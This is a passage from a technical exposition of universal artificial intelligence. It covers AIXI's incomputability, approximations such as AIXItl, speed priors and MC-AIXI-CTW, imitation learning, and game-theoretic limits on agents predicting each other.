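No version of AIXI is computable on any universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes those actions, and 1 forever after its first departure from them. As in Orseau's argument, AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, which is zero here, while departing is always worth at least the environment's starting weight w. Once the estimate drops below w, AIXI must depart from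 its own actions, which is impossible.

Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise it couldn't guide practical research. Near-optimal AIXI and a version of BayesExp, the exploring agent from the previous section, both meet this standard. The tolerance ε can shrink towards zero over time.

The standard is weak, however. No program can calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy, since the estimates would then amount to an ordinary computation. Hutter says the estimates converge extremely slowly and have no direct practical use.

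### AIXItl: searching all short programs

Hutter proposed AIXItl as a computable alternative. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and use at most t units of computing time per action.

Hutter rejects the obvious way to apply such limits, which is to restrict the mixture to environments that meet them and then plan as AIXI does. He shows that this takes about 2^l times as long as exhaustive planning in a known environment, and he rejects it because even matching exhaustive planning would achieve little. A chess program that searches exhaustively plays badly if it must move in a reasonable time.

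AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could be chosen by printing a huge number, so AIXItl considers only programs for which there is a mathematical proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under ξ.

No program can compute that expected reward, but one can approach it from below. A program that stops after a fixed time and prints the best lower estimate so far therefore never prints too high a number, and this is provable. With enough time, such programs come arbitrarily close to the best possible value. The algorithm works as follows:

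1. Generate every string of a chosen length l_P and check whether it is a valid proof that some program's estimates are never too high. Keep the programs that have such proofs.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for t units of time. If it hasn't finished, set its estimate to 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

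Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimates are always at least as high as those of any program that meets the three limits. AIXItl needs time of order t × 2^l to choose each action. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible programs. A computer that ran a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

Faster computers wouldn't help much. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power for AI grows tenfold each year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Even if all of that growth applied to AIXItl, ten years of it would only reduce the wait to about 4,000 years. Each year would let AIXItl search programs just over three bits longer in the same time.

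The search for proofs takes even longer. A proof about a program has to include the program, so l_P must be larger than l, and the search takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P). If l_P is 200 bits, there are about 1.6 × 10^60 strings to check.

The theorem also has limitations that more computing power wouldn't remove. A program may choose excellent actions without having a short proof of how good they are. If no program has a provable estimate above 0, AIXItl has no basis for choosing between them. The program with the highest estimate can also change at every step, so each program must be able to continue from actions that other programs chose. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is difficult even for a good player.

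### Giving slow programs less weight

AIXItl treats all programs within its time limit alike and cuts off the rest. A speed prior, of the kind Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, instead gives a program less weight the longer it runs. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the probability of x. Doubling the running time therefore reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length, and running for a million steps reduces it as much as adding about 20 bits.

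This makes the probability computable. Suppose a computer has run every program for a million steps. The programs that still haven't printed x can add no more than a millionth in total, because their length weights sum to at most one and each is divided by more than a million. The computer can skip programs longer than a million bits, since it couldn't have read all their code in that time. We can therefore bound the error in the estimate, which is never possible with M.

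The speed prior predicts well if the data are quick to compute. If a program of ℓ bits takes n² steps to print n symbols, the total logarithmic loss is at most ℓ + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million symbols, that is about 40 bits more than the program's length. But if the program takes 2^n steps, the bound is ℓ + n bits, which is no better than the loss from giving each symbol probability 1/2. M would still learn this sequence. A speed prior is therefore a good choice only if the source of the data doesn't need much more computation than the predictor can perform.

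### MC-AIXI-CTW, a working agent from 2011

Veness, Ng and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), calling it the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a much smaller one, and AIXI's full search over future actions with random sampling.

The smaller mixture comes from context-tree weighting, a method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. Each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from the last few. A tree for the weather might look only at yesterday if yesterday was wet, and also at the day before if yesterday was dry. For each such case, it counts how often a one and a zero have followed. After s ones and f zeros, it gives the next one a probability of

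(s + ½) / (s + f + 1)

The mixture includes every tree up to a chosen depth, with more weight on smaller trees. There are 5 trees of depth two or less, and 458,330 of depth five or less. Because the trees share branches, the method doesn't need to calculate them separately. At each branching point, it averages the prediction from stopping there with the prediction from looking one symbol further back. A new bit changes the counts along only one path, so updating even a deep mixture takes little computation.

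This would help the commuter in the city where dry and wet days alternate. Over 21 days that begin and end dry, ten dry days are followed by wet ones and ten wet days by dry ones. A tree that uses the previous day's weather then gives a chance of rain the next day of 10.5/11, or about 95 percent, while a tree that ignores it gives 50 percent. If the two trees started with equal weights, the odds in favour of the first would now be about 185,000 to 1.

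However, these trees cannot learn the digits of π. A program that calculates the digits has to keep track of its position in the sequence, but a tree predicts from only the last few symbols. Using trees therefore replaces M's class of all programs with a much smaller set of hypotheses. In the agent's version, the recent symbols include the agent's own actions, but the trees predict only percepts.

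Veness and colleagues prove a version of Solomonoff's error bound for any such mixture. For every hypothesis ρ in the class, the expected squared errors over n steps sum to at most

−ln w(ρ) + D_n(μ, ρ)

where w(ρ) is the starting weight of ρ and D_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment μ and ρ over those steps. If μ is in the class, D_n is zero for ρ = μ and the bound stays finite, as it does for M. If no hypothesis fits well, D_n keeps growing and the guarantee becomes useless. For data like the digits of π, this bound is no help.

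For planning, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions from random samples of possible futures. With two actions and four percepts, the full calculation would have to cover about 10^18 futures of 20 steps. The agent instead builds a small part of this tree and repeats four operations until it runs out of time:

1. Follow the existing tree from the present, favouring actions with high estimated values but sometimes trying others.
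2. Add a new point where the path leaves the tree.
3. Continue from there with a simple rule for choosing actions and with percepts drawn from the mixture, until the path reaches the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the path.

The search updates the mixture along each imagined path, so it can account for what the agent would learn from an action. In principle, this preserves AIXI's reason for exploring, although limited sampling may miss a benefit that appears only after a long, unpromising series of steps.

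Veness and colleagues report encouraging results on a variety of problems with chance events and hidden information. Their agent shows that a working program can be built by dividing AIXI into a Bayesian mixture and a planner. It is much weaker evidence that such a program approximates AIXI in general, because the trees can describe only a tiny part of AIXI's class of environments.

### Neural networks and Solomonoff induction

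One could also train a neural network to imitate M. The training data would be the output of a universal machine fed with random bits, which has distribution M by definition. The network's average loss on these strings is lowest when its predictions match M's. In practice, one has to stop each program after a limited time, so the network would learn a time-limited version of M.

Long programs are a problem for this approach. Random bits produce a particular 60-bit program about once in 10^18 attempts, so the training data would probably never include its output. M still gives that program its proper weight, and dominance guarantees that M will learn to predict the output. A network would have to generalise from the outputs it was trained on, and the definition of M doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise correctly.

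Like M, a language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and its training minimises the same logarithmic loss that M's guarantees limit. Some people describe language models as approximate Solomonoff inductors, but that would require them to predict nearly as well as M. The guarantees show only that M does nearly as well as any computable predictor, including any language model. Putnam's argument shows that no language model can do nearly as well as M on all computable sequences. A testable version of the claim would have to specify a set of programs and show that a model learns their outputs with little more loss than M would have.

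*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) makes one part of the connection precise. The paper considers a statistical model with adjustable parameters, such as a small neural network. A Bayesian averages over all settings of the parameters instead of choosing one. The probability that this average gives to the data is called the evidence, written Z. Parameters vary continuously, while M is a sum over separate programs, so it isn't obvious that M can match Z.

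Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that does. It uses its random input bits to choose a region of parameter values and prints data according to the values at the region's centre. As it prints more data, it narrows the region, fast enough that the total error stays bounded. For data of any length, the probability of printing them is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of Z. Since M dominates every program, its logarithmic loss is at most

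−log₂ Z + (the program's length in bits) + 2.4 bits

With this construction, the program has to describe only the model and the starting weights of its parameters. One could instead compare M with a trained network by writing the network's parameters into the program, but for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, this would add 16 billion bits to the bound.

A theorem by Sumio Watanabe implies that the loss from averaging over a model's parameter settings exceeds the loss of the best setting by about λ log n after n draws, when n is large. Here λ is the model's learning coefficient. The theorem assumes independent draws from one source and some technical conditions. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters, so a model with 100 parameters would lose about 1,000 extra bits over a million draws. In many other models, including neural networks, different parameter settings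 can give the same predictions, and λ can then be smaller.

This upper bound on M's loss shows that M does almost as well as Bayesian averaging over the parameters of a network, but not that a network does almost as well as M. It also doesn't cover ordinary training, which gradually adjusts a single setting of the parameters. The formula with λ assumes independent draws, while the words in a text depend on one another.

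### Can the theory have both convergence and computability?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have standard replies to two common objections. The first objection is that the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders can reply that the predictions from any two machines almost surely converge, so the choice stops mattering in the long run. The second objection is that no computer can compute M, to which they can reply that computers can approximate it.

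These replies conflict, because computable approximations don't have to converge with each other. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different sequences.

Suppose two commuters in the city of alternating weather use the same machine but different limits on program length, and only the second commuter's limit is high enough to include the alternating rule. The first has only the two coins from earlier, one fair and one biased, and keeps forecasting a 50 percent chance of rain. The second becomes almost certain of each day's weather. Their forecasts never agree, however many days they observe. They also grow further apart on whether the pattern will last forever, since the first gives this probability zero and the second's probability approaches one.

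The convergence argument therefore applies to a predictor that nobody can run. Someone who defends an approximation instead has to explain why it is the right one, and can no longer say that the choice won't matter in the end.

One response is to treat M as a person's real prior and the approximation as a tool for working out what M implies, much as someone can believe in exact arithmetic while using a calculator that rounds. But it is hard to explain what it means for a person or a machine to hold an uncomputable prior. If everything an agent does follows from a computable prior, it is unclear why we should say the agent really holds a different one.

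Another response is to keep raising the limits on program length and running time as the data accumulate. This helps with any program that was left out at first. But if a program sets how fast the limits rise, the whole procedure is still one computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it as well.

The most promising response is to accept an explicit limit. A predictor could, for example, give positive weight to every program that prints its first n symbols within n³ steps. A computer can calculate this mixture to any precision, although slowly, and the mixture learns every sequence in its class. Two such predictors on different machines will eventually agree on any sequence that both classes contain. If translating between the machines slows programs down only moderately, both classes will contain every sequence that takes well under n³ steps to compute. This approach requires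 a stronger assumption about the world, that the source of the data is fast as well as computable.

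## Does predicting another agent mean simulating it?

AIXI treats other agents as part of the environment and has no separate theory of them. The moves of an opponent or a colleague reach AIXI as percepts, just as the weather does. Predicting another agent is therefore a case of predicting the environment, and the earlier error bounds apply to it.

### What another agent costs in bits

Suppose one program describes everything in the environment except a certain agent's decisions, and another computes that agent's policy. A short piece of code can join the two, so

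K(μ) ≤ K(rest of the world) + K(policy) + a constant

For one yes-or-no prediction per step, the expected sum of squared errors over all future steps is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2. A policy of 10,000 bits, about as long as 1,250 characters of text, raises this bound by at most about 3,466. In the version that Veness and colleagues prove for agents, the errors are summed over every possible percept, and the same policy raises the bound by at most about 6,931.

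The agent's random choices don't increase K, because K measures only the length of the program that gives their probabilities. Agents who resemble each other also add little to K. A thousand players with the same 10,000-bit policy take only slightly more bits to describe than one, since the description needs to contain the policy only once.

The bound is less useful for complicated agents. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, and no shorter description, would raise it by about 5.5 billion. Hutter's rough figure for an agent's lifetime was four billion steps, and the squared error at each step can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed four billion anyway and the bound guarantees nothing. AIXI might still learn the network's behaviour much sooner than the bound suggests, because the bound is only an upper limit.

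All of this assumes that a program can compute the other agent's policy. Because no program can compute AIXI's own policy, problems arise when the other agent is also predicting AIXI. The next section discusses this case.

### A player who repeats a winning rock

Suppose AIXI plays a long series of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise picks a move at random. AIXI receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

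A simple case has just two hypotheses, that the player always picks at random and that the player has the habit. If the habit takes 20 more bits to describe, the odds against it start at about a million to one. The odds in favour of the habit triple each time the player repeats a winning rock, because that move has a probability of 1 under the habit hypothesis and 1/3 under the random one, and they stay the same in every other round. After 13 repeats, the habit hypothesis has the larger weight.

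AIXI doesn't have to wait that long to exploit the habit. If the player moves at random, every move has an expected reward of 0, so acting as if the habit were real doesn't lower AIXI's expected reward. With at least two rounds left, AIXI plays scissors, the only move that loses to rock, and plays paper after each such loss.

| Strategy against this player | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 |
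| Random moves, but paper after a loss to rock | 0.10 |
| Scissors, but paper after a loss to rock | 0.25 |

An agent that looked only one round ahead would have no reason to choose scissors in the random rounds. The extra reward comes from steering the player into the one situation where the next move is certain. That situation arises about once every four rounds, so the 13 repeats take about 52 rounds.

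### Containing, running and needing a simulation

Saying that AIXI beats this player by simulating them could mean that the mixture contains a simulation of the player, that evaluating the mixture runs this simulation, or that AIXI couldn't have predicted so well without one. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The mixture contains every program, so for any agent whose internal steps are computable, it contains programs that simulate those steps. It also contains simulations of countless agents that don't exist. All these simulations are in the mixture before the first percept arrives, so their presence has nothing to do with successful prediction.

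The standard method of evaluating the mixture runs all programs in parallel, including the one that simulates the other agent. AIXI's weights depend only on length, so a program that needs a billion steps for each move gets the same weight as an equally long one that needs ten, and the method has to keep running both. A later section discusses whether simulated agents with aims of their own could affect the predictions.

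This applies to one method, however. M is defined as a sum over programs, and that sum has a value even if nobody runs them. Other methods can take shortcuts. Context-tree weighting, described in the previous section, calculates a mixture of hundreds of thousands of trees without evaluating them one by one. Similarly, a procedure for estimating M could sometimes prove what a program will print instead of running it for a long time.

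Neither of these implies the remaining claim, that accurate prediction requires simulating the agent. Programs that work differently can behave identically. Suppose the rock player is a person who believes in lucky streaks, and a program that reproduces their reasoning takes 10,000 bits. If a 50-bit program gives the same move probabilities after every history, it has 2^9,950 times the weight of the longer one. No data can change this ratio, because both programs always make the same predictions. AIXI's confidence then comes almost entirely from the shorter program, which doesn't represent any beliefs about luck.

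Prediction can use even cruder shortcuts. Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its beginning. More capable predictors can learn to copy an endlessly repeated string from past observations. Someone who endlessly repeats a script of a million arbitrary moves has a complexity of over a million bits, but a few lines of code can predict every move after the first full cycle.

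A defender of the claim could reply that these agents are too simple. A person can answer more questions than any table could list, so a program of reasonable length that gives the same answers has to compute them. It is plausible that this computation would somewhat resemble the person's reasoning, but the answers don't determine the steps, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. To show that a good predictor must reproduce an agent's internal steps, one would have to define which steps matter and prove that no short program can avoid them.

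Data on what an agent did also don't show what it would do in situations that never arose. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the rock player never wins with rock, so the habit never shows. An observer who knows nothing of the habit and gives each move a probability of 1/3 predicts these games as well as anyone could. The odds against the habit therefore stay at a million to one, even after a billion rounds.

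In a more extreme example, Kusum starts with any predictor that gives every string a positive probability. At each of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, Kusum doubles or halves the odds that the next bit is a one, using an uncomputable sequence of bits to decide which. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so the old and new probabilities of any string differ by at most a factor of two. The original predictor therefore loses at most one bit more in total than the altered one, however long the data. Yet no program can compute the altered probabilities from the original ones. Even near-perfect prediction on every possible sequence therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictor contains the information needed to reconstruct what it predicts.

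### Imitating a demonstrator

For many purposes, predicting an agent's behaviour is enough. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) ask how closely a learner can reproduce the behaviour of another agent, called the demonstrator, when it acts in the demonstrator's place. Earlier theoretical work assumed that the environment restarts, so a learner that crashed a car would get a new one. In their setting it never restarts, so an early mistake can change everything that follows.

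The imitator starts with a countable class of possible policies for the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step it either acts or asks the demonstrator to act, and it updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts. It chooses as follows:

1. Rank the policies by current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
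2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of these top policies gives it, and choose the action with that probability.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose an imitator of the rock player still considers both the habit and the random hypothesis plausible, and has just won with rock for the first time. The habit gives rock a probability of 1, and the random hypothesis gives each move 1/3. The imitator plays each move with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, so it plays rock with probability 1/3, never plays the other moves, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 2/3. It asks because its top policies disagree, as they do when the record doesn't settle what the demonstrator would do.

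Cohen and colleagues prove that it asks less and less. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of actions and w the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, then

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over all steps, so θ has to shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking. The probability that the true policy always stays among the top policies is at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this bound is 99 percent. As long as the true policy stays among the top policies, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

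These results hold only if the true policy is in the class and α is smaller than that policy's prior weight, which the designer has to estimate without knowing the policy. The demonstrator must also remain available indefinitely. The class can be very broad. If it consists of all programs that run in linear time, for example, the imitator is computable.

Two further theorems assume a fair setting, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. One of them limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of whole histories and those under the demonstrator. Over t steps, this divergence grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the divergence per step goes to zero.

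The other theorem concerns disasters. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, apart from the small chance that the true policy drops out of the top set. This holds however bad the event is, which is attractive for a learner that acts in the real world. But with two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−73,000), even over a single step. The theorem establishes that very safe behaviour carries over in principle, but it couldn't certify any actual imitator as safe.

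The bound on asking is similarly loose. In a simulated example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 policies, with α set to 10^(−14). Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left. Clients make about 12,300 requests per run, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4 percent of them. If all policies start with equal weights, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10^50, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway, because each step adds at most 1.

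Passive prediction has much better guarantees than imitation. For a 10,000-bit policy, w is about 2^(−10,000) and α has to be smaller still, so the bound rises from about 3,466 for passive prediction to above 2^40,000 for the imitator. One reason is that the imitator relies on a few leading policies rather than the full weighted average. When a predictor picks leading hypotheses, its errors typically grow with 1/w, while the errors of a full mixture grow with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive requests, which would usually raise the true policy's weight quickly unless its rivals behave almost identically at first.

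### A simple rule in an uncomputable world

The prediction bounds assume that a program can compute the probabilities of the whole environment. That seems too strict for predicting one agent in it. Suppose the commuter's neighbour carries an umbrella on wet days and no others. Anyone who looks out of the window can predict whether the neighbour will carry one, even if no program could generate the weather.

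Each day can be recorded as two bits, one for the weather and one for the neighbour's choice, so that every second bit repeats the one before it. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that plain M can fail to learn this pattern, while normalised M learns it, as noted in the section on prediction. The "selected bits" are those that a computable rule determines, while the others may be arbitrary.

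Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that M predicts the neighbour well. M dominates the hypothesis that the weather is a fair coin and the neighbour follows the weather. This hypothesis loses one bit a day, all of it on the weather, so M's total loss is at most one bit a day plus a constant. But if M predicts the weather better than a coin toss, it loses less than one bit a day there, and it can lose the difference on the neighbour and still satisfy the bound.

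The proof for normalised M starts with the programs that print the record so far and then get the neighbour wrong. Because the rule is computable, one can cut off each program's output where it first breaks the rule, which leaves a description of one finite string with a definite end. The combined weight of such descriptions is at most about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the string. The programs that get the neighbour right don't have to end there, and their combined weight becomes ever larger by comparison. The wrong choice's share of the probability therefore goes to zero.

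Plain M fails because of its missing probability. For any number n, one can build a string by watching M's estimates rise and, whenever the estimate for one continuation exceeds 2^(−n), adding the other bit. Each addition excludes a continuation with probability above 2^(−n). The total probability is at most 1, so the process must stop, and when it does, neither continuation has probability above 2^(−n). The string has probability at least about 2^(−K(n)), since a program needs only n to build it. For large n, K(n) is far smaller than n, so after seeing this string, M gives almost all its probability to the data stopping there.

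Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an endless sequence, which can serve as the weather. On infinitely many days, M then gives the neighbour's correct choice a probability that is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. In the long run M still gives the correct choice more probability than the wrong one, and normalisation removes the shortfall. Such weather has to follow M's own estimates closely, so the failure hardly matters in practice. But it shows that a guarantee about predicting the neighbour can depend on whether M is normalised, a technical choice that makes no difference to Solomonoff's theorem.

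The 2011 proof for normalised M relies on an unpublished result that other mathematicians shared privately, and it doesn't show how fast normalised M learns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show this with a different proof. They also think that plain M fails only in some versions. For a rule with a program of k bits, they prove that the squared errors on the selected bits have a finite sum, but their bound on that sum grows roughly as 4^k. One extra bit in the rule's program can therefore quadruple the bound, whereas one extra bit in a computable source's program adds only 0.35 to Solomonoff's bound. They don't know whether the exponential growth is necessary.

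They obtain a better bound on the squared errors for rules that, like the neighbour, answer yes or no to each input within a fixed computable time limit. This bound grows only slightly faster than k³. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour films, where the rule is simple but a realistic source of films would be enormously complex. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow to infinity, though very slowly, even for a trivial rule.

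AIXI avoids part of this problem because it treats its own actions as inputs and doesn't have to predict them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that a mixture of this kind learns any deterministic k-bit rule for responding to the inputs, with total error at most k ln 2 plus a constant. If an opponent answers AIXI's moves by a fixed 10,000-bit rule, the probabilities that AIXI gives to wrong answers add up to at most about 6,931, plus the constant. The bound holds for any inputs, even if no program could generate AIXI's moves. It doesn't cover the neighbour, who responds to the weather, because AIXI receives the weather as a percept and has to predict that too.

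Neighbours seldom follow a rule every time. One who takes an umbrella on nine wet days out of ten follows a partly random rule. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether normalised M learns such rules. Kusum proves that a version of Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle does, but the question remains open for the ordinary version.

### The player who does the opposite

A computable predictor is a particular program, so another agent can contain a copy of it. Legg considers predictors that read the sequence so far and guess the next bit, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. For any such predictor, one can write a contrarian program that runs it at every step and prints the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Guessing randomly helps, but by Putnam's argument the predictor is still right at most about half the time.

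Legg adds that a contrarian sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant, because a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant. Otherwise its own contrarian sequence would be among those it has to learn.

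Predictors of almost exactly this complexity exist. Legg's construction stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols. It then follows the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the data. Once there is enough data, only the h programs that never stop printing can print enough symbols, and the guesses become correct. For n = 10,000, storing h takes about 10,028 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds a constant.

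Finding h is difficult because no general method can tell which programs go on printing forever. Legg also proves that any consistent formal system able to express the question has a limit on n. Programs that learn all sequences of complexity up to n still exist above this limit, but the system can't prove that any particular program is one of them. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems and machines.

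These limits are less restrictive for agents that act quickly. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose n-th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. To predict the symbol after the first n, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It therefore learns to predict any deterministic agent that has to move within a fixed time, however complex the agent is. But the predictor is far too slow to use, since its total step limit exceeds 10^60 by the hundredth prediction. A contrarian, which always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, would have to do at least as much work, so no physical player could keep this up for long. A practical predictor is much easier to defeat, because an opponent needs only a copy of its code and enough time to run it before each move.

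M can learn to predict all these contrarians. If a predictor has a complexity of a million bits, its contrarian has at most slightly more, and M gives the contrarian's next bit a probability below one half only about a million times, while the predictor itself is wrong forever. A different computable predictor could learn this contrarian, but it would have its own contrarian. AIXI's mixture can therefore learn to predict every deterministic computable agent it observes, which no single computable agent can do. No program can compute M's own contrarian, and AIXI's guarantees don't extend to it.

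## What happens when the other agent is predicting back?

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. AIXI can learn to beat an opponent with a fixed, computable rule. If both players are AIXI, each has to predict an agent that is predicting it.

### Why neither AIXI is among the other's hypotheses

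Suppose both players are ordinary programs and player 1 tries to find player 2's choice by running player 2's program. That program begins by running player 1's program, which runs player 2's again, and neither ever reaches a choice. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that a cleverer method wouldn't help. If player 1 were certain to show heads, player 2 would predict this and show tails. Player 1 would predict that and also show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Every fixed pair of choices fails in the same way, because the losing player would have predicted the loss and chosen differently.

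AIXI isn't a program, so it doesn't get stuck in this loop, and its choice is well defined. But its hypotheses must be lower semicomputable. If a program could approach AIXI's action probabilities from below, it could also compute them, because they add up to one. No program can compute AIXI's policy, so an environment that contains an AIXI opponent is not among AIXI's hypotheses, and neither the dominance inequality nor the convergence theorem applies. The two agents might still predict each other well, but this isn't guaranteed.

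A more powerful computer doesn't solve the problem. An agent with an oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs perfectly, but not other programs that use the same oracle. Kusum notes that the same limit applies to every deterministic oracle. The best predictor for programs that use an oracle needs a stronger oracle, and the same is then true for programs that use the stronger one.

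### The grain-of-truth problem

A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies that the other players actually follow. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) derives strong results from this condition for games that the same players repeat forever while discounting future rewards. Each player sees all the moves, knows their own rewards, and plays a best response to their private beliefs about the others.

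Kalai and Lehrer prove that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately and approximately play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. For any tolerance ε, play eventually resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by such a change.

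The prediction result uses the same reasoning as Solomonoff's theorem. If player 1 gives a probability of 1/1,000 to player 2's true policy, the expected squared errors in predicting player 2's moves add up to at most (ln 1,000)/2, or about 3.5, over the whole infinite game. Once player 1's predictions are nearly right, a best response to them is nearly a best response to player 2.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which policies in the class other agents follow. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy a positive probability. Restricting the class to computable policies makes it countable, but a best response to a mixture of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the class.

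A small class of policies can contain the best response to an opponent drawn from the same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each policy in the example class cooperates until a certain date, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until the opponent's date is likely to be close, and that policy is in the class. The class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to defect and then offer cooperation again, and no policy in the enlarged class does that.

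A class that seems reasonable can also fail completely. Suppose that each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and predicts with Laplace's rule. Each player wants only to win the next round and shows heads when both choices look equally good. The first twelve rounds are then:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
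| Player 1 | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | H | H |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H | H | H |

Before round 6, player 2 gives heads a probability of 4/7, although player 1 is certain to show tails. Each player expects the other to act like a coin toss, but their best responses to that expectation produce long, predictable runs. Neither player's true policy is a coin toss of any bias, so neither prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the other player's true policy zero probability.

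### Two impossibility results

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, credit the economist John Nachbar with first arguing that prediction and rationality conflict even for players who plan ahead. His results of 1997 and 2005 concern repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which it is better to foresee the opponent's policy than to have the opponent foresee one's own action. Matching pennies is such a game. No class of policies can then meet all of these conditions:

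- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a policy, such as exchanging heads and tails, give another policy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every policy that randomises, the class has a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

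The conflict is easiest to see when player 1's best policy is deterministic. If player 2 follows the same policy with heads and tails exchanged, player 2 wins every round. Symmetry puts this opponent in the class, so player 1 should learn to predict it. But player 1 would then start to win, which contradicts player 2 winning every round. Purity extends the argument to policies that randomise.

Foster and Young assume that the players are uncertain about each other's rewards, but make no assumptions about the class, the priors or how the players learn. Before the game starts, a small random amount from a continuous range changes each reward. Everyone knows the range, but only the player who receives the reward learns the exact result. Forecasts can depend on the moves so far but not on these private amounts.

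Foster and Young illustrate this with players who win snacks instead of money. Suppose player 2 expects heads with probability 0.127. An exactly rational player randomises only if both actions then have the same expected reward. In ordinary matching pennies, this happens at a forecast of one half. With random changes to the rewards, the break-even forecast is some arbitrary number such as 0.5137… A player can make only countably many forecasts over all possible histories, so the chance that any of them equals the break-even forecast is zero.

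Each player therefore always strictly prefers one action and takes it with certainty. If both forecasts were nearly right, each player would foresee the other's action, and the one about to lose would switch, so at least one forecast must be badly wrong in every round. This version of the argument covers players who care only about the next reward. Foster and Young extend the conclusion to players who plan ahead, and prove that in some games, with probability one, at least one player's average squared error never goes to zero.

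The coin-believers above never learn to predict each other, but an outside observer might notice nothing wrong, because both show heads about half the time in the long run, as the equilibrium would suggest. The theorem also depends on exact maximisation. If the random changes are no larger than a thousandth and the players ignore differences that small, both can toss fair coins and predict each other correctly.

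### How a reflective oracle answers

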